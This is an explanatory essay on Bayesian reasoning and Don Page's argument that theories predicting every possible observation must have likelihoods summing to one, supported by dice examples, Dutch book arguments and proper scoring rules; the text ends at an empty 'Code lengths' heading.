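# Theories that predict every possible observation, and why their probabilities must sum to one

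## How an observation gives credit to a theory

Some theories entail that every possible observation occurs. In certain models of an infinite universe, every physically possible arrangement of matter exists somewhere. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world. Whatever anyone observes, such a theory correctly predicted that someone would observe it. How much this success counts in the theory's favour is a question for probability theory and epistemology, the study of what justifies belief. The physicist Don Page (2014) argued in *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* that the success is too easy to achieve unless each theory must assign the possible observations probabilities that sum to one.

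Before a die is thrown, a forecaster predicts that it will show a one, and also a two, and so on through six. The die shows a six, and the forecaster claims a hit. The prediction did include a six, but most people would give the forecaster no credit, and would give some to a rival who had predicted only a six. Bayesian reasoning, the theory of how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis, can explain exactly why.

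### Bayes' theorem

One theory about the die is that it is fair, so each face has a probability of 1/6. Another is that it is loaded, with a probability of 0.95 for a six and 0.01 for each of the other five faces. Someone throws the die once and gets a six.

The prior probability of a theory, written P(T), is its probability before we take the observation into account. Suppose the die came from a drawer in which one die in ten is loaded. Then the theory that the die is loaded has a prior of 0.1, and the theory that it is fair has a prior of 0.9. Priors are rarely this easy to find. For theories of the whole universe, we have no such proportion to measure, and Page treats the priors as subjective and usually higher for simpler theories.

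A probability of this sort measures confidence in a hypothesis. The die on the table is either loaded or not, and throwing it again won't change that. For this reason, frequentist statisticians refuse to assign probabilities to hypotheses. Bayesians have assigned them since Laplace, who gave a probability of 0.99991 that his estimate of Saturn's mass, relative to the Sun's, was right to within one per cent. Loredo and Wolpert (2024) use this case in *Bayesian inference* to show what the frequentist rule excludes. Saturn has one mass, so for a frequentist the probability that it lies in Laplace's range can only be 0 or 1.

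The likelihood of a theory, P(O|T), is the probability that the theory gives to the observation actually made. The upright bar means "given". Here the loaded theory has a likelihood of 0.95 and the fair theory a likelihood of 1/6, or about 0.167. The term is easy to misread, because in ordinary English "likely" and "probable" mean the same. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who introduced the technical sense, warned in 1922 that likelihood "is not here used loosely as a synonym of probability". The philosopher Elliott Sober (2015) illustrates the difference in *The probabilistic turn*. You hear noise from the attic. The theory that gremlins are bowling up there makes the noise very probable, so it has a high likelihood, but the theory itself is very improbable.

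What one usually wants is the posterior probability, P(T|O): the probability of the theory once the observation is in. Bayes' theorem supplies it, and the derivation takes two lines. The probability that the theory is true and the observation also occurs is P(T) × P(O|T). It is equally P(O) × P(T|O). Set these equal, divide by P(O), and the result is the ordinary form of the theorem:

P(T|O) = P(T) × P(O|T) / P(O)

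The denominator, P(O), is the probability of the observation for someone who does not yet know which theory is true. If exactly one theory on a list is true, it is the sum

P(O) = P(T₁) × P(O|T₁) + P(T₂) × P(O|T₂) + …

and so on to the end of the list. In words, P(O) is the average of the theories' likelihoods, with each theory weighted by its prior.

For the die, P(O) is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 1/6, which is 0.095 + 0.15, or 0.245. The posterior probability of the loaded theory is therefore 0.095/0.245, about 0.39, and that of the fair theory is about 0.61. Observing one six has almost quadrupled the probability that the die is loaded, from 0.1 to 0.39, but the die is still more likely to be fair.

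The same theorem has an odds form, which compares two theories directly:

P(T₁|O) / P(T₂|O) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(O|T₁) / P(O|T₂)]

The last bracket, the ratio of the two likelihoods, is the Bayes factor. For a loaded die against a fair one, it is 0.95 divided by 1/6, or 5.7. The odds on the loaded die started at 1 to 9, and the six multiplies them by 5.7, giving 5.7 to 9. A second six would multiply them by 5.7 again, to about 32.5 to 9, making the probability of a loaded die 0.78. The calculation no longer needs P(O), which is often the hardest of the quantities to find.

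In the odds form, the likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. If two theories give an observation the same probability, the observation doesn't change the odds between them. Some philosophers and statisticians, known as likelihoodists, keep the likelihood ratios and drop the priors. In Sober's example, Arthur Eddington observes the bending of light during a solar eclipse, and a likelihoodist notes only that general relativity made Eddington's data more probable than Newtonian mechanics did. Likelihoodists and Bayesians both take account of observations only through likelihoods, so whether a theorist may claim a likelihood of one for anything that happens matters as much to likelihoodists as to Bayesians.

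### What counts as credit

Divide both sides of the theorem by the prior:

P(T|O) / P(T) = P(O|T) / P(O)

The left side is the factor by which the observation multiplies the theory's probability. The observation gives credit to the theory when this factor is greater than one, so that the theory's probability rises. The right side shows that this happens if and only if the theory's likelihood exceeds the average likelihood of all the theories considered, weighted by their priors. When the die lands on six, the loaded theory has a likelihood of 0.95 and the average is 0.245, so the loaded theory's probability is multiplied by 3.9. The fair theory has a likelihood of 0.167, so its probability is multiplied by 0.68 and it loses credit.

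The average includes the theory being tested, but a number exceeds an average that includes it only if it exceeds the average of the rest. A theory therefore gains credit when it gives the observation a higher probability than its rivals do on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives this condition, stating that an observation is evidence for a hypothesis just when it is more probable on the hypothesis than on its negation. Philosophers disagree about how to measure the amount of credit. Some use the ratio above, others the difference between posterior and prior, and others the ratio of the likelihoods on the hypothesis and on its negation. All of these measures agree on whether a theory has gained or lost credit.

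A theory can therefore gain credit only if another loses it, because the posteriors of all the theories on the list must add up to one, as the priors did. A similar balance applies to observations. If a six raises the probability that the die is loaded, the absence of a six must lower it, in this case from 0.1 to below 0.01. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on confirmation gives an example from Dawes. A forensic psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse as evidence of the father's guilt, but would also have taken the lack of a report as evidence of guilt, on the ground that violence had prompted the denial. Each reading may sound reasonable alone, but if the report raises the probability of guilt, the lack of a report must lower it.

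A theory can give an observation a high probability and still lose credit when the observation is made. Suppose a witness to the throw tells us only that the die did not show a two. The fair theory gives this a probability of 5/6, or about 0.83, but the loaded theory gives it 0.99. The weighted average is 0.849, so the probability of the fair theory falls from 0.90 to 0.88. A theory can also gain credit from an observation to which it gave a low probability. Sober imagines an observation with probability 0.001 on one theory and 0.000001 on another. Neither theory predicts it in any ordinary sense, yet it favours the first by a thousand to one. If those were the only two candidates and they started with equal probabilities, the first would finish with a probability of 0.999.

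Consistency with the observation is weaker still. The fair theory is consistent with a six, yet the six lowered its probability by about a third. Both theories are consistent with every face of the die, so consistency alone can't decide between them. It only keeps a theory from being eliminated. A theory that rules the observation out has a likelihood of zero, so its posterior is zero however high its prior was, which is how falsification appears in Bayes' theorem.

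A theory can gain credit and still be improbable. Sober gives the example of a tuberculosis test that comes out positive for 96 per cent of people with the disease and 2 per cent of people without it. A positive result gives the hypothesis of disease a great deal of credit, with a Bayes factor of 48. But if one person in a thousand has the disease, the result raises the probability of disease only from 0.001 to about 0.046. The hypothesis that the patient is healthy has lost credit, even though its probability is still above 0.95. A second positive result, if the two tests are independent, brings the probability of disease to about 0.7.

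An absurd theory can gain credit in the same way. Drawing an ace from a pack of cards gives a Bayes factor of 13 in favour of a pack made up entirely of aces over an ordinary one. Anyone who finds this ridiculous is relying on what they knew about packs of cards before the draw, and that knowledge belongs in the prior.

Credit also depends on which theories are on the list. If we replace the fair die with one that has a six on every face, and give it and the loaded die equal priors, a six has likelihoods of 1 and 0.95, which average 0.975. The loaded theory now loses a little credit when a six is thrown, where before it gained a lot, even though the loaded die is the same. In science the list is nearly always incomplete. To find the likelihood of "general relativity is false", we would need a weighted average over every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. The Bayes factor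 between two definite theories avoids this problem because it doesn't change when a third is added.

### Two directions of summing

A partition is a list of possible observations of which exactly one is made. For a throw of the die, the six faces form a partition, and so do "a two" and "not a two". "An even number" and "a six" do not, because a six would make both true and a three would make neither true. The probabilities that a theory gives to the members of a partition must add up to one, but those it gives to an arbitrary list of observations need not.

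The two theories of the die, set out against the partition into six faces, make a small table.

| | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Loaded die | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Column total | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 1.117 | |

Each row lists the probabilities of the different faces under one theory. They sum to one because the die will show exactly one face. The entries in a column are likelihoods, the probabilities of the same observation under different theories. For example, one column contains the probability of a six if the die is fair and the probability of a six if it is loaded. Likelihoods don't have to sum to any particular number. They total more than one in the last column and much less in the others, and adding a third theory would generally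 change every column total.

People mix up the two directions often enough that textbooks warn against it. In *Data analysis recipes*, the astronomer Hogg (2012) says that for continuous quantities, the probability of *a* given *b* must integrate to one over *a*, but that one can "absolutely never" integrate it over *b*, because the result would have meaningless units. Loredo and Wolpert compare likelihood to temperature, which has a value at each point of a room but no meaningful total. Heat does have a total, and one gets from temperature to heat by multiplying by the amount of material and its capacity to hold heat. Similarly, one multiplies likelihoods by priors before adding them up. Multiplying the entries in the last column by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.15 and 0.095. Dividing both by their sum, 0.245, gives the posteriors, which add up to one down the column.

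The likelihoods of a single observation need not sum to one over theories. Giving the loaded die 0.95 for a six therefore doesn't limit the fair die to 0.05, and its probability of a six is still 1/6. Each theory's own probabilities must sum to one over the possible observations, and the forecaster who announced every face breaks this rule. Claiming a complete success whichever face comes up means writing a one under each of the six, so that row sums to six. The one in the last column would be allowed if the rest of the row were zeros, as it is for the die with a six on every face.

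## The argument that predicting everything is too cheap

Some cosmological theories resemble the forecaster who announces every face of a die. If the universe is large enough, a theory may entail that our observation occurs somewhere in it and that countless other observations occur elsewhere. The physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, argued that all we know from our data is that they exist in at least one place. On this view, the likelihood of a theory is the probability that someone, somewhere, has our data. Any two theories that make this certain then fit the data equally well, however else they differ. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, replied that if this were the right likelihood, physicists could stop work, because they would already have the best possible theory, which is that everything possible exists.

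### The steps of the argument

Call this the all-predicting theory. The case for it goes like this:

1. If the theory is true, every possible observation occurs.
2. The likelihood of a theory is the probability it gives to our observation's existing somewhere.
3. The all-predicting theory therefore has a likelihood of one, the highest there is, whatever we observe.
4. The theory is very simple, and simpler theories have higher priors.
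5. Its posterior is therefore higher than that of any more complicated theory, whatever we observe.

The conclusion does follow from the premises. Because a rival's likelihood can be at most one, observations can increase the all-predicting theory's lead over the rival but never reduce it.

Observations then have almost no effect beyond eliminating theories that rule out what we see. Page (2007), in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*, takes the simplest theory to be that nothing exists, which any observation refutes. The next simplest is that everything exists, and it then wins because of its prior, "with essentially no influence from observations". Someone who knew only that an observation had been made, and not which one, could have reached the same conclusion.

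The theory may not be as simple as the phrase "everything possible" suggests, because it isn't obvious what is possible, and simplicity may depend on what one already knows. The computer scientist Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives an example that avoids this vagueness. Writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), produces an endless string that contains every finite pattern of zeros and ones. If the whole history of the observable universe could be encoded as a finite string, this string would contain it. A one-line rule would then generate a perfect description of our universe, along with a description of every other. Hutter calls this "a theory of nothing". To predict anything from it, we would have to know where in the string our universe is, and specifying the place takes as much information as specifying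 the universe.

Page rejects the second step, which treats existence as likelihood. He doesn't deny that simple theories deserve higher priors, or that a vast number of different observations may occur. He favours the many-worlds view of quantum theory, in which they do. A theory with many universes might be the best explanation of what we see, but that would depend on its prior and on a likelihood that wasn't guaranteed to be high.

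If an observation's existence counts as its likelihood, a theory that predicts every observation cannot fail. Ordinarily, a theorist who raises the probability of one observation must lower the probability of others, and the theory does badly if one of those is observed. A theory that predicts everything gets the maximum likelihood for the actual observation without having singled it out. Page calls this "too cheap", a way of "supposedly explaining everything but actually explaining nothing", and in the 2007 paper compares it to giving a theory steroids.

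The same problem arises even for theories on which not everything exists. Page (2008), in *Typicality Derived*, imagines a billion widely separated observers who each toss twenty coins. You are one of them, and you get twenty tails. If the coins are fair, the probability of this result in your own tosses is less than one in a million, but the probability that at least one of the billion observers gets it falls short of one by less than 10⁻⁴¹⁴. If every coin has tails on both sides, your result is certain. Using the probability for your own tosses as the likelihood, twenty tails favour the two-tailed coins by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. They favour neither theory if the likelihood is instead the probability that at least one observer gets twenty tails.

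Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, agree that the probability of our data existing somewhere approaches one for any theory consistent with the data, so it can't distinguish between those theories. To compare theories in a large universe, they add an assumption about which of the observers we are. Baxter (2026), however, defends using existence as evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* argues that, if life is rare, the fact that a life-bearing history is actual favors theories with many histories.

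### Ten possible observations

A small example shows how much the disputed step matters. Suppose there are ten possible observations, and we will make exactly one of them. A rival theory gives the first a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among the remaining nine, so each gets 1/18, or about 0.056. According to the all-predicting theory, all ten observations occur. The table shows the rival and two ways of scoring the all-predicting theory.

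| | First observation | Each of the other nine | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival theory | 0.5 | 0.056 | 1 |
| All-predicting theory, existence counted as likelihood | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| All-predicting theory, one unit shared equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Suppose the two theories have equal priors and we make the first observation. If we count an observation's existence as a likelihood of 1, the Bayes factor is 1 to 0.5, and the all-predicting theory is favored by 2 to 1, even though the rival gave half its probability to this one observation out of ten. If we had made any of the other nine observations, the all-predicting theory would have been favored by 18 to 1.

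More evidence makes this worse. Suppose we make k observations, each from a new list of ten possibilities, and each time we observe the one to which the rival theory gave a probability of 0.5. If the observations are independent under the rival theory, its likelihood for the whole series is 0.5ᵏ. The all-predicting theory still has a likelihood of one, because every series of observations occurs somewhere. Its lead is therefore 2ᵏ to 1, or 1,024 to 1 after ten observations, so the rival theory is almost refuted by a long run of its own successes.

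With one unit of probability shared equally, the all-predicting theory has a likelihood of only 0.1 for the first observation. The evidence now favors the rival by 5 to 1, and by 5ᵏ to 1 after k such observations. The result also depends again on what we observe. If we had made one of the nine observations that were improbable under the rival, the evidence would have favored the all-predicting theory by 1.8 to 1.

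A large advantage in the priors doesn't remove this influence. Suppose the all-predicting theory starts with a prior 100 times the rival's because it is simpler. One observation of the kind the rival favours cuts that lead to 20 to 1, a second cuts it to 4 to 1, and a third puts the rival ahead by 5 to 4. When existence counted as likelihood, the same three observations would have increased the all-predicting theory's lead to 800 to 1.

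### One unit for each theory

The rule that produces the last row of the table is the normalisation principle. It requires that, for each theory T, the probabilities of all the possible observations O₁, O₂ and so on satisfy

P(O₁|T) + P(O₂|T) + … = 1

Page would compare only theories whose probabilities sum to one over the same list of possible observations. If a theory rules out an item on the list, the theorist assigns that item a probability of zero. The list might contain possible conscious experiences, possible bodies of scientific data, or complete physical descriptions of planets. The argument works with any of these, provided that the items are distinct alternatives and all of one kind.

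Requiring probabilities to sum to one is not enough if theorists may choose the list of alternatives after making an observation. They could then list two alternatives, "this observation exists somewhere" and "this observation exists nowhere". The all-predicting theory gives these probabilities of one and zero, which sum to one, so it still gets a perfect score whatever we observe. Page excludes this with two further conditions. We must choose the list independently of the observation we use to test the theories, and each possible observation must single out exactly one item on the list. The list of two fails the first condition because it was made to fit what we saw. It fails the second because a person who sees something else can't tell whether our observation exists elsewhere, so can't tell which item is true.

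Page compares constructing theories to a contest. For each theory, a theorist has one unit of probability to distribute among the possible observations, and may put it all on one observation or spread it so widely that each gets hardly any. Judges then assign the theory a prior according to its simplicity. Once an observation is made, the probability the theorist gave it serves as the likelihood in Bayes' theorem.

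*Does God So Love the Multiverse?* (Page 2008) considers a theory on which nothing exists except your experience at this moment. Its likelihood is one, but it has to list every detail of the experience without deriving any of them from an outside world, so it is very complex and its prior is tiny. The theory that predicts all observations equally has a high prior but a tiny likelihood. Neither theory is likely to have the highest posterior probability.

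Page illustrates the compromise with three theories. The first has a prior of one in ten million and a likelihood of one. The second has a prior of 0.001 and a likelihood of 0.01. The third has nearly all the prior probability, 0.9989999, but a likelihood of one in ten million, as it would if it divided its probability equally among ten million possible observations. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives about 0.0000001, 0.00001 and 0.0000001, so the posteriors are about 1, 98 and 1 per cent. If we instead gave the third theory a likelihood of one because our observation is among its ten million, its posterior would be 99.999 per cent.

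Because a theory's probabilities must sum to one, adding observers to it can also lower the probability it gives our observation. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, applies this to Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance fluctuations and mostly have disordered experiences. In a simple example, one theory has only ordinary observers, who make each of ten orderly observations once. If every occurrence counts equally, the theory gives our own orderly observation a probability of 1/10. A second theory adds Boltzmann brains, which make each of 1,000 possible observations 100 times, including the ten orderly ones. Our observation now occurs 101 times instead of once, but there are 100,010 occurrences in total, so its probability falls to about 0.001, and the theory's likelihood is about a hundred times smaller than the first theory's. On the existence rule, both theories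 would have a likelihood of one, because our observation occurs in both.

### Equal shares of an infinite list

The all-predicting theory has a more serious problem if the number of possible observations is infinite. Suppose a theorist gives each observation a probability of 0.001. The probabilities of the first thousand add up to one, which leaves nothing for the infinitely many others. With a probability of one millionth, the same thing happens after a million observations. Any equal probability above zero will bring the total to one or more after finitely many observations, so the only equal probability that keeps the total from exceeding one is zero.

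But a list of zeros adds up to zero, so this doesn't satisfy the normalisation principle either. Olum (2012) points out in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* that no probability distribution gives equal weight to every member of a countably infinite set, an endless set whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Page writes the equal share as 1/∞ = 0. This is best read as a limit, since the share for each of N possible observations is 1/N, which approaches zero as N grows. On either reading, what we see doesn't support the theory. Page concludes that its posterior probability is zero unless we gave all the prior probability to theories of this kind, in which case Bayes' theorem would have us divide zero by zero.

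If the list is finite but enormous, the likelihood is tiny but not zero, and a sufficiently large prior could in principle make up for it. If the list is infinite, a theorist can use unequal shares that add up to one, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But the theory must then specify, in addition to "everything exists", which observations get the large shares. Page notes that this makes the theory more complicated and lowers its prior.

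### Whether a lower prior would do instead

A theorist might ignore the rule and submit a theory that assigns a probability of one to every observation. Page says that the judges can compensate by lowering the theory's prior, although he thinks it clearer for theorists to normalise their own probabilities and for judges only to set the priors. If the judges really could compensate, the normalisation principle would be only a convenient convention.

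For a single observation, the judges can correct the problem by lowering the theory's prior instead of normalising its probabilities. Let Z be the sum of the probabilities that a theory gives to the possible observations. Normalising the theory means dividing each probability by Z. The posterior depends on the product of the prior and the likelihood, so dividing the prior by Z has the same effect. In the example with ten observations, Z is 10. When the judges cut the all-predicting theory's prior to a tenth of its rival's, its 2 to 1 lead after the first observation becomes a 5 to 1 deficit, which is the correct result.

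A second independent observation partly undoes the correction, because the all-predicting theory again gets a likelihood of one instead of the proper 0.1, and the judges have already set its prior. The table shows the odds in favour of the rival as we repeat the observation to which the rival assigned a probability of 0.5.

| Number of observations | Shares add up to one | Prior divided by 10 once |
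|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 2 | 25 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 125 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |
| 4 | 625 to 1 | 0.625 to 1 |

By the fourth observation, the all-predicting theory is ahead again, though the rival has been right every time. To get the correct odds after k observations, the judges would have to divide the prior by Zᵏ. A larger penalty at the start only delays the reversal. If the judges divide the prior by a million, the all-predicting theory takes the lead at the twentieth observation, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

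The remark can be defended by following Page, who counts everything the observer knows, including memories, as a single observation. With k results in memory there are 10ᵏ possible observations, so Z is 10ᵏ and dividing the prior by it once is enough. But the next result makes the list of possible observations ten times longer, and the judges must cut the prior again. A prior that has to change with the amount of data is not a probability assigned before the data, so the correction belongs in the likelihood.

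Only a prior of zero would stop the unnormalised version from winning, however many observations we make. Page considers this too, and says that, if pressed, he would accept that his principle amounts to giving zero prior probability to every theory whose likelihoods don't sum to one. This disqualifies the unnormalised version whatever we observe, so the theorist has to supply a normalised version before the evidence can count for or against it.

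### Predictions that can all come true

Page compares the normalisation principle to the demand that a theory be mathematically consistent. The comparison is fair for the forecaster with the die, but the theorist who predicts every observation is in a different position, because the claim that one observation exists is consistent with the claim that another does too.

Page illustrates the difference with coin tosses. If one observer tosses two fair coins, the probabilities of getting no heads, one head and two heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to one. Suppose instead that two observers, far apart, each toss two fair coins. The probability that at least one of them gets no heads is 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. For one head it is 1 − (1/2)², or 3/4, and for two heads it is 7/16 again. These probabilities add up to 13/8. The total is more than one because the two observers can get different results,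 so two of these outcomes can occur together.

"Someone gets no heads", "someone gets one head" and "someone gets two heads" can all be true together, so their probabilities need not sum to one. With enough observers, each claim has a probability close to one, and the total is close to three. If every possible observation certainly exists, each existence claim has a probability of exactly one, and this breaks no axiom. A defender of the all-predicting theory can therefore admit that its success comes easily and still deny any error in probability. To show such an error, Page needs the evidence to be that we make this observation, rather than that someone does, because our making it rules out our making a different one instead.

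## Why the probabilities of rival outcomes must sum to one

If the evidence is that we make an observation, and not only that someone makes it, the possible observations are mutually exclusive, like the results of a die roll. People use probabilities to reason consistently, price bets, judge forecasts and compress messages. Each of these uses gives a reason why a theory can't assign a probability of one to every possible observation, but each reason depends on an assumption that a defender of such a theory could dispute.

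### The axioms of probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three axioms of probability. No probability is negative. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a probability of one. The third axiom, called additivity, is that if two propositions are incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

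Take a theory T with a prior above zero, and a partition of n possible observations. If T is true, it is true together with exactly one of them. These n combinations are incompatible, so additivity gives

P(T) = P(O₁ and T) + P(O₂ and T) + … + P(Oₙ and T)

The probability of an observation given the theory is P(O and T) divided by P(T). Dividing the whole equation by P(T) therefore gives

1 = P(O₁|T) + P(O₂|T) + … + P(Oₙ|T)

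which is the normalisation principle for a finite list. Two outcomes are enough to show where the forecaster with the die went wrong. If a one has a probability of 1, everything incompatible with a one has a probability of 0, and that includes a two.

The derivation requires additivity and a list of items that exclude one another. Page imagines a universe with 1,000 regions, where the observer in one region sees D₁ and the observers in the other 999 see D₂. Both observations certainly exist, so each has an existence probability of 1, and the two add up to 2. If every region counts equally, the first-person probabilities are 0.001 and 0.999. Both pairs of numbers obey the axioms, so the axioms don't determine which pair belongs in Bayes' theorem.

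### Bets on a theory's predictions

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the probability axioms by considering what happens to someone whose bets violate them. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the outcome a probability of 0.3 should consider 30 cents a fair price for buying or selling the ticket. De Finetti proved in 1931 that a bookmaker who accepts bets in both directions avoids a sure loss if and only if the prices obey the axioms. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) restates this result in the language of modern finance.

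A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The encyclopedia's supplement on the subject describes someone who gives a probability of 0.51 to both a statement and its negation. This person will pay $1.02 for two tickets that together return $1. Someone who gives a probability of one to each of ten exclusive outcomes will pay $10 for tickets that return $1. With n such outcomes, the loss is n − 1 dollars. If the probabilities add up to less than one, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead. A person whose probabilities total 0.9 would sell the full set for 90 cents and then owe a dollar.

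P(O|T) is the probability of an observation if the theory is true, so betting on a theory's predictions requires a different kind of ticket. Someone can agree that the all-predicting theory makes an observation certain and still refuse to pay a dollar for an ordinary ticket on that observation, because the theory may be false. De Finetti's solution was a bet with a refund, which *Interpreting connexive principles in coherence-based probability logic* (2021) defines. If the theory is true, the ticket pays out if the observation occurs and loses if it doesn't. If the theory is false, the bookmaker cancels the bet and refunds the price.

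Ten such tickets at a dollar each lose $9 if the theory is true. If it is false, the buyer gets all $10 back, so the loss isn't yet certain. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) deals with this by defining coherence so that the case in which every bet is off doesn't count. The bookmaker can also make the loss certain by adding one more bet. Suppose the buyer gives the theory a probability of one half. The bookmaker sells the buyer an ordinary ticket, with no refund, that returns $9 if the theory is true, at the fair price of $4.50. The buyer now loses $4.50 whether or not the theory is true. If it is true, the buyer loses $9 on the ten tickets and gains $4.50 on the extra one. If it is false, the buyer gets the $10 back but loses the $4.50 paid for the extra ticket.

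If the buyer's prior is p, the same construction guarantees a loss of 9p dollars. The buyer avoids this loss only if the prior is zero. When pressed, Page gave a prior of zero to theories whose likelihoods don't sum to one.

Bets with refunds also support the definition of conditional probability used in the derivation from the axioms. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) considers a bet on T, a bet on O and T together, and a bet on O that is refunded if T is false. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book from the three bets unless the third price equals the second divided by the first.

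Critics reply that a hypothetical sure loss proves little about belief, since a person can refuse to bet. The bookmaker might also buy the ten tickets for $10 instead of selling them, leaving the person with a sure gain of $9. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book", and asks why the possibility of a sure loss should count against a set of beliefs if the possibility of a sure gain doesn't count in its favour. He repairs the argument by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Another objection is that two prices can be fair separately without being fair together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus, and so might accept either of two $2 bets but not both. A practical difficulty with theories of the whole universe is that it may never be possible to settle a bet on T.

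Many defenders treat the bets only as a way of exposing an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone bets. Armendt, in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993), sets up an artificial situation in which an agent must announce prices and a cunning opponent, who knows no more about the world than the agent does, chooses the bets. The agent's loss shows that the agent has valued the same thing in two ways. Ten one-dollar tickets, exactly one of which will pay, are together worth a dollar, but an agent who gives every outcome a probability of one values them at ten dollars. Critics answer that adding up the ten prices already assumes that values are additive, which is close to what the argument is meant to establish. The bus fare example shows why someone might reject a package of individually fair bets, but it gives no reason to value a certain dollar at ten dollars. The encyclopedia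 concludes only that, under idealised assumptions about how beliefs guide choices, the argument reveals a defect in the agent's evaluations.

*Coherence of countably many bets* (2013) explains that an argument from finitely many bets supports additivity only for finite lists of outcomes. De Finetti declined to extend the axiom to infinite lists. Without that extension, a theory can give each of infinitely many observations a probability of zero even though one of them is certain to be made, so it can assign the equal probabilities that Page's rule excludes. This doesn't help the theory that predicts every observation, because its likelihood would still be zero. Its probabilities also couldn't add up to more than one, because some finite set of them would already total more than one, and a bookmaker could sell tickets on just those outcomes for a sure profit.

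### Scoring forecasts

Meteorologists faced a practical version of this problem when they began to grade probability forecasts. A scoring rule turns a forecast and the outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters expect no other report to score better than the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that dishonest forecasters couldn't exploit.

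The obvious rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, is not proper. Eliezer Yudkowsky shows this in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* with a light that flashes red 60% of the time, blue 20% and green 20%. A player divides a dollar of play money among the colours and receives in real money the amount placed on the colour that flashes. Dividing it honestly, with 60 cents on red and 20 on each of the others, earns an average of 44 cents, while putting the whole dollar on red earns an average of 60 cents.

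Yudkowsky uses the logarithm of the probability as the score instead. A forecaster who gives green 60 per cent on the first flash and blue 25 per cent on the second has given the sequence green-blue a probability of 15 per cent. The total score should be the same whether we score the two forecasts separately and add the results or score them as one forecast of the sequence. With logarithms it is, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

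Yudkowsky assumes, without arguing for it, that the probabilities of rival outcomes can total no more than 100 per cent, and describes what follows. He compares probability to a fixed lump of clay that a forecaster distributes over the possible outcomes, so putting more on one means taking some from the others. Suppose an experiment yields a whole number from 0 to 99. One hypothesis gives 90 per cent to 51, and another gives 90 per cent to "a number in the fifties". If 51 comes up, both have predicted successfully, but the first is favoured by 10 to 1 because the second had to divide its 90 per cent among ten numbers. To give 90 per cent to each number in the fifties, the second hypothesis would need a total of 900 per cent.

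If probabilities did not have to sum to one, a forecaster could write any number up to one beside each outcome. Writing one beside all of them would earn a logarithmic score of log 1, which is zero, whatever happened. This is the highest possible score, since the logarithm of any smaller number is negative. In the example with ten observations, a forecaster who honestly gives each a probability of 0.1 scores about −3.3 using base-2 logarithms. The forecaster who writes ten ones always scores higher without indicating which observation to expect.

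Fixing the total at one makes honesty the best policy. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities the forecaster believes, all above zero, and q₁, q₂ and so on the ones the forecaster reports. The expected advantage of reporting the q's instead of the p's is

p₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + p₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + …

The natural logarithm of x is never more than x − 1, and equals it only when x is 1. Taking x to be q/p, each term p ln(q/p) is at most q − p, so the sum is at most the total of the q's minus the total of the p's. If both totals are one, the advantage can't exceed zero, and it is zero only when every q equals its p. If the reported numbers may add up to ten, the same reasoning only limits the advantage to nine, so it no longer shows that honest reporting is best.

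Dawid and Musio (2014) point out in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* that the logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between two models' logarithmic scores. A theory allowed to assign probability one to every possible outcome therefore has the same unfair advantage in Bayes' theorem as a dishonest forecaster who does so under the logarithmic score.

However, the argument is close to circular as a proof of the rule. Waghmare and Ziegel define scoring rules only for forecasts that are already probability distributions, so "proper" has no meaning for a forecast of ten ones. One could also allow forecasts with any total and change the score instead. Brier's rule penalises squared errors, and a common version sums them over all outcomes. A forecaster who writes ten ones is exactly right about the outcome that occurs and wrong by one about each of the other nine,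 for a penalty of 9. Writing 0.1 ten times gives a penalty of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1², or 0.9. The forecast of ten ones therefore gets ten times the penalty whichever outcome occurs, even without a rule that forecasts must sum to one.

A Bayesian can't penalize a theory for the probabilities it gave to outcomes that didn't happen, because Bayes' theorem uses only the probability it gave to the observation actually made. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the logarithmic score is the only proper score that depends on this number alone, apart from rescaling it or adding a constant. The total probability therefore has to be limited, or a theory could score well whatever happened by giving every outcome a high probability.

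### Code lengths

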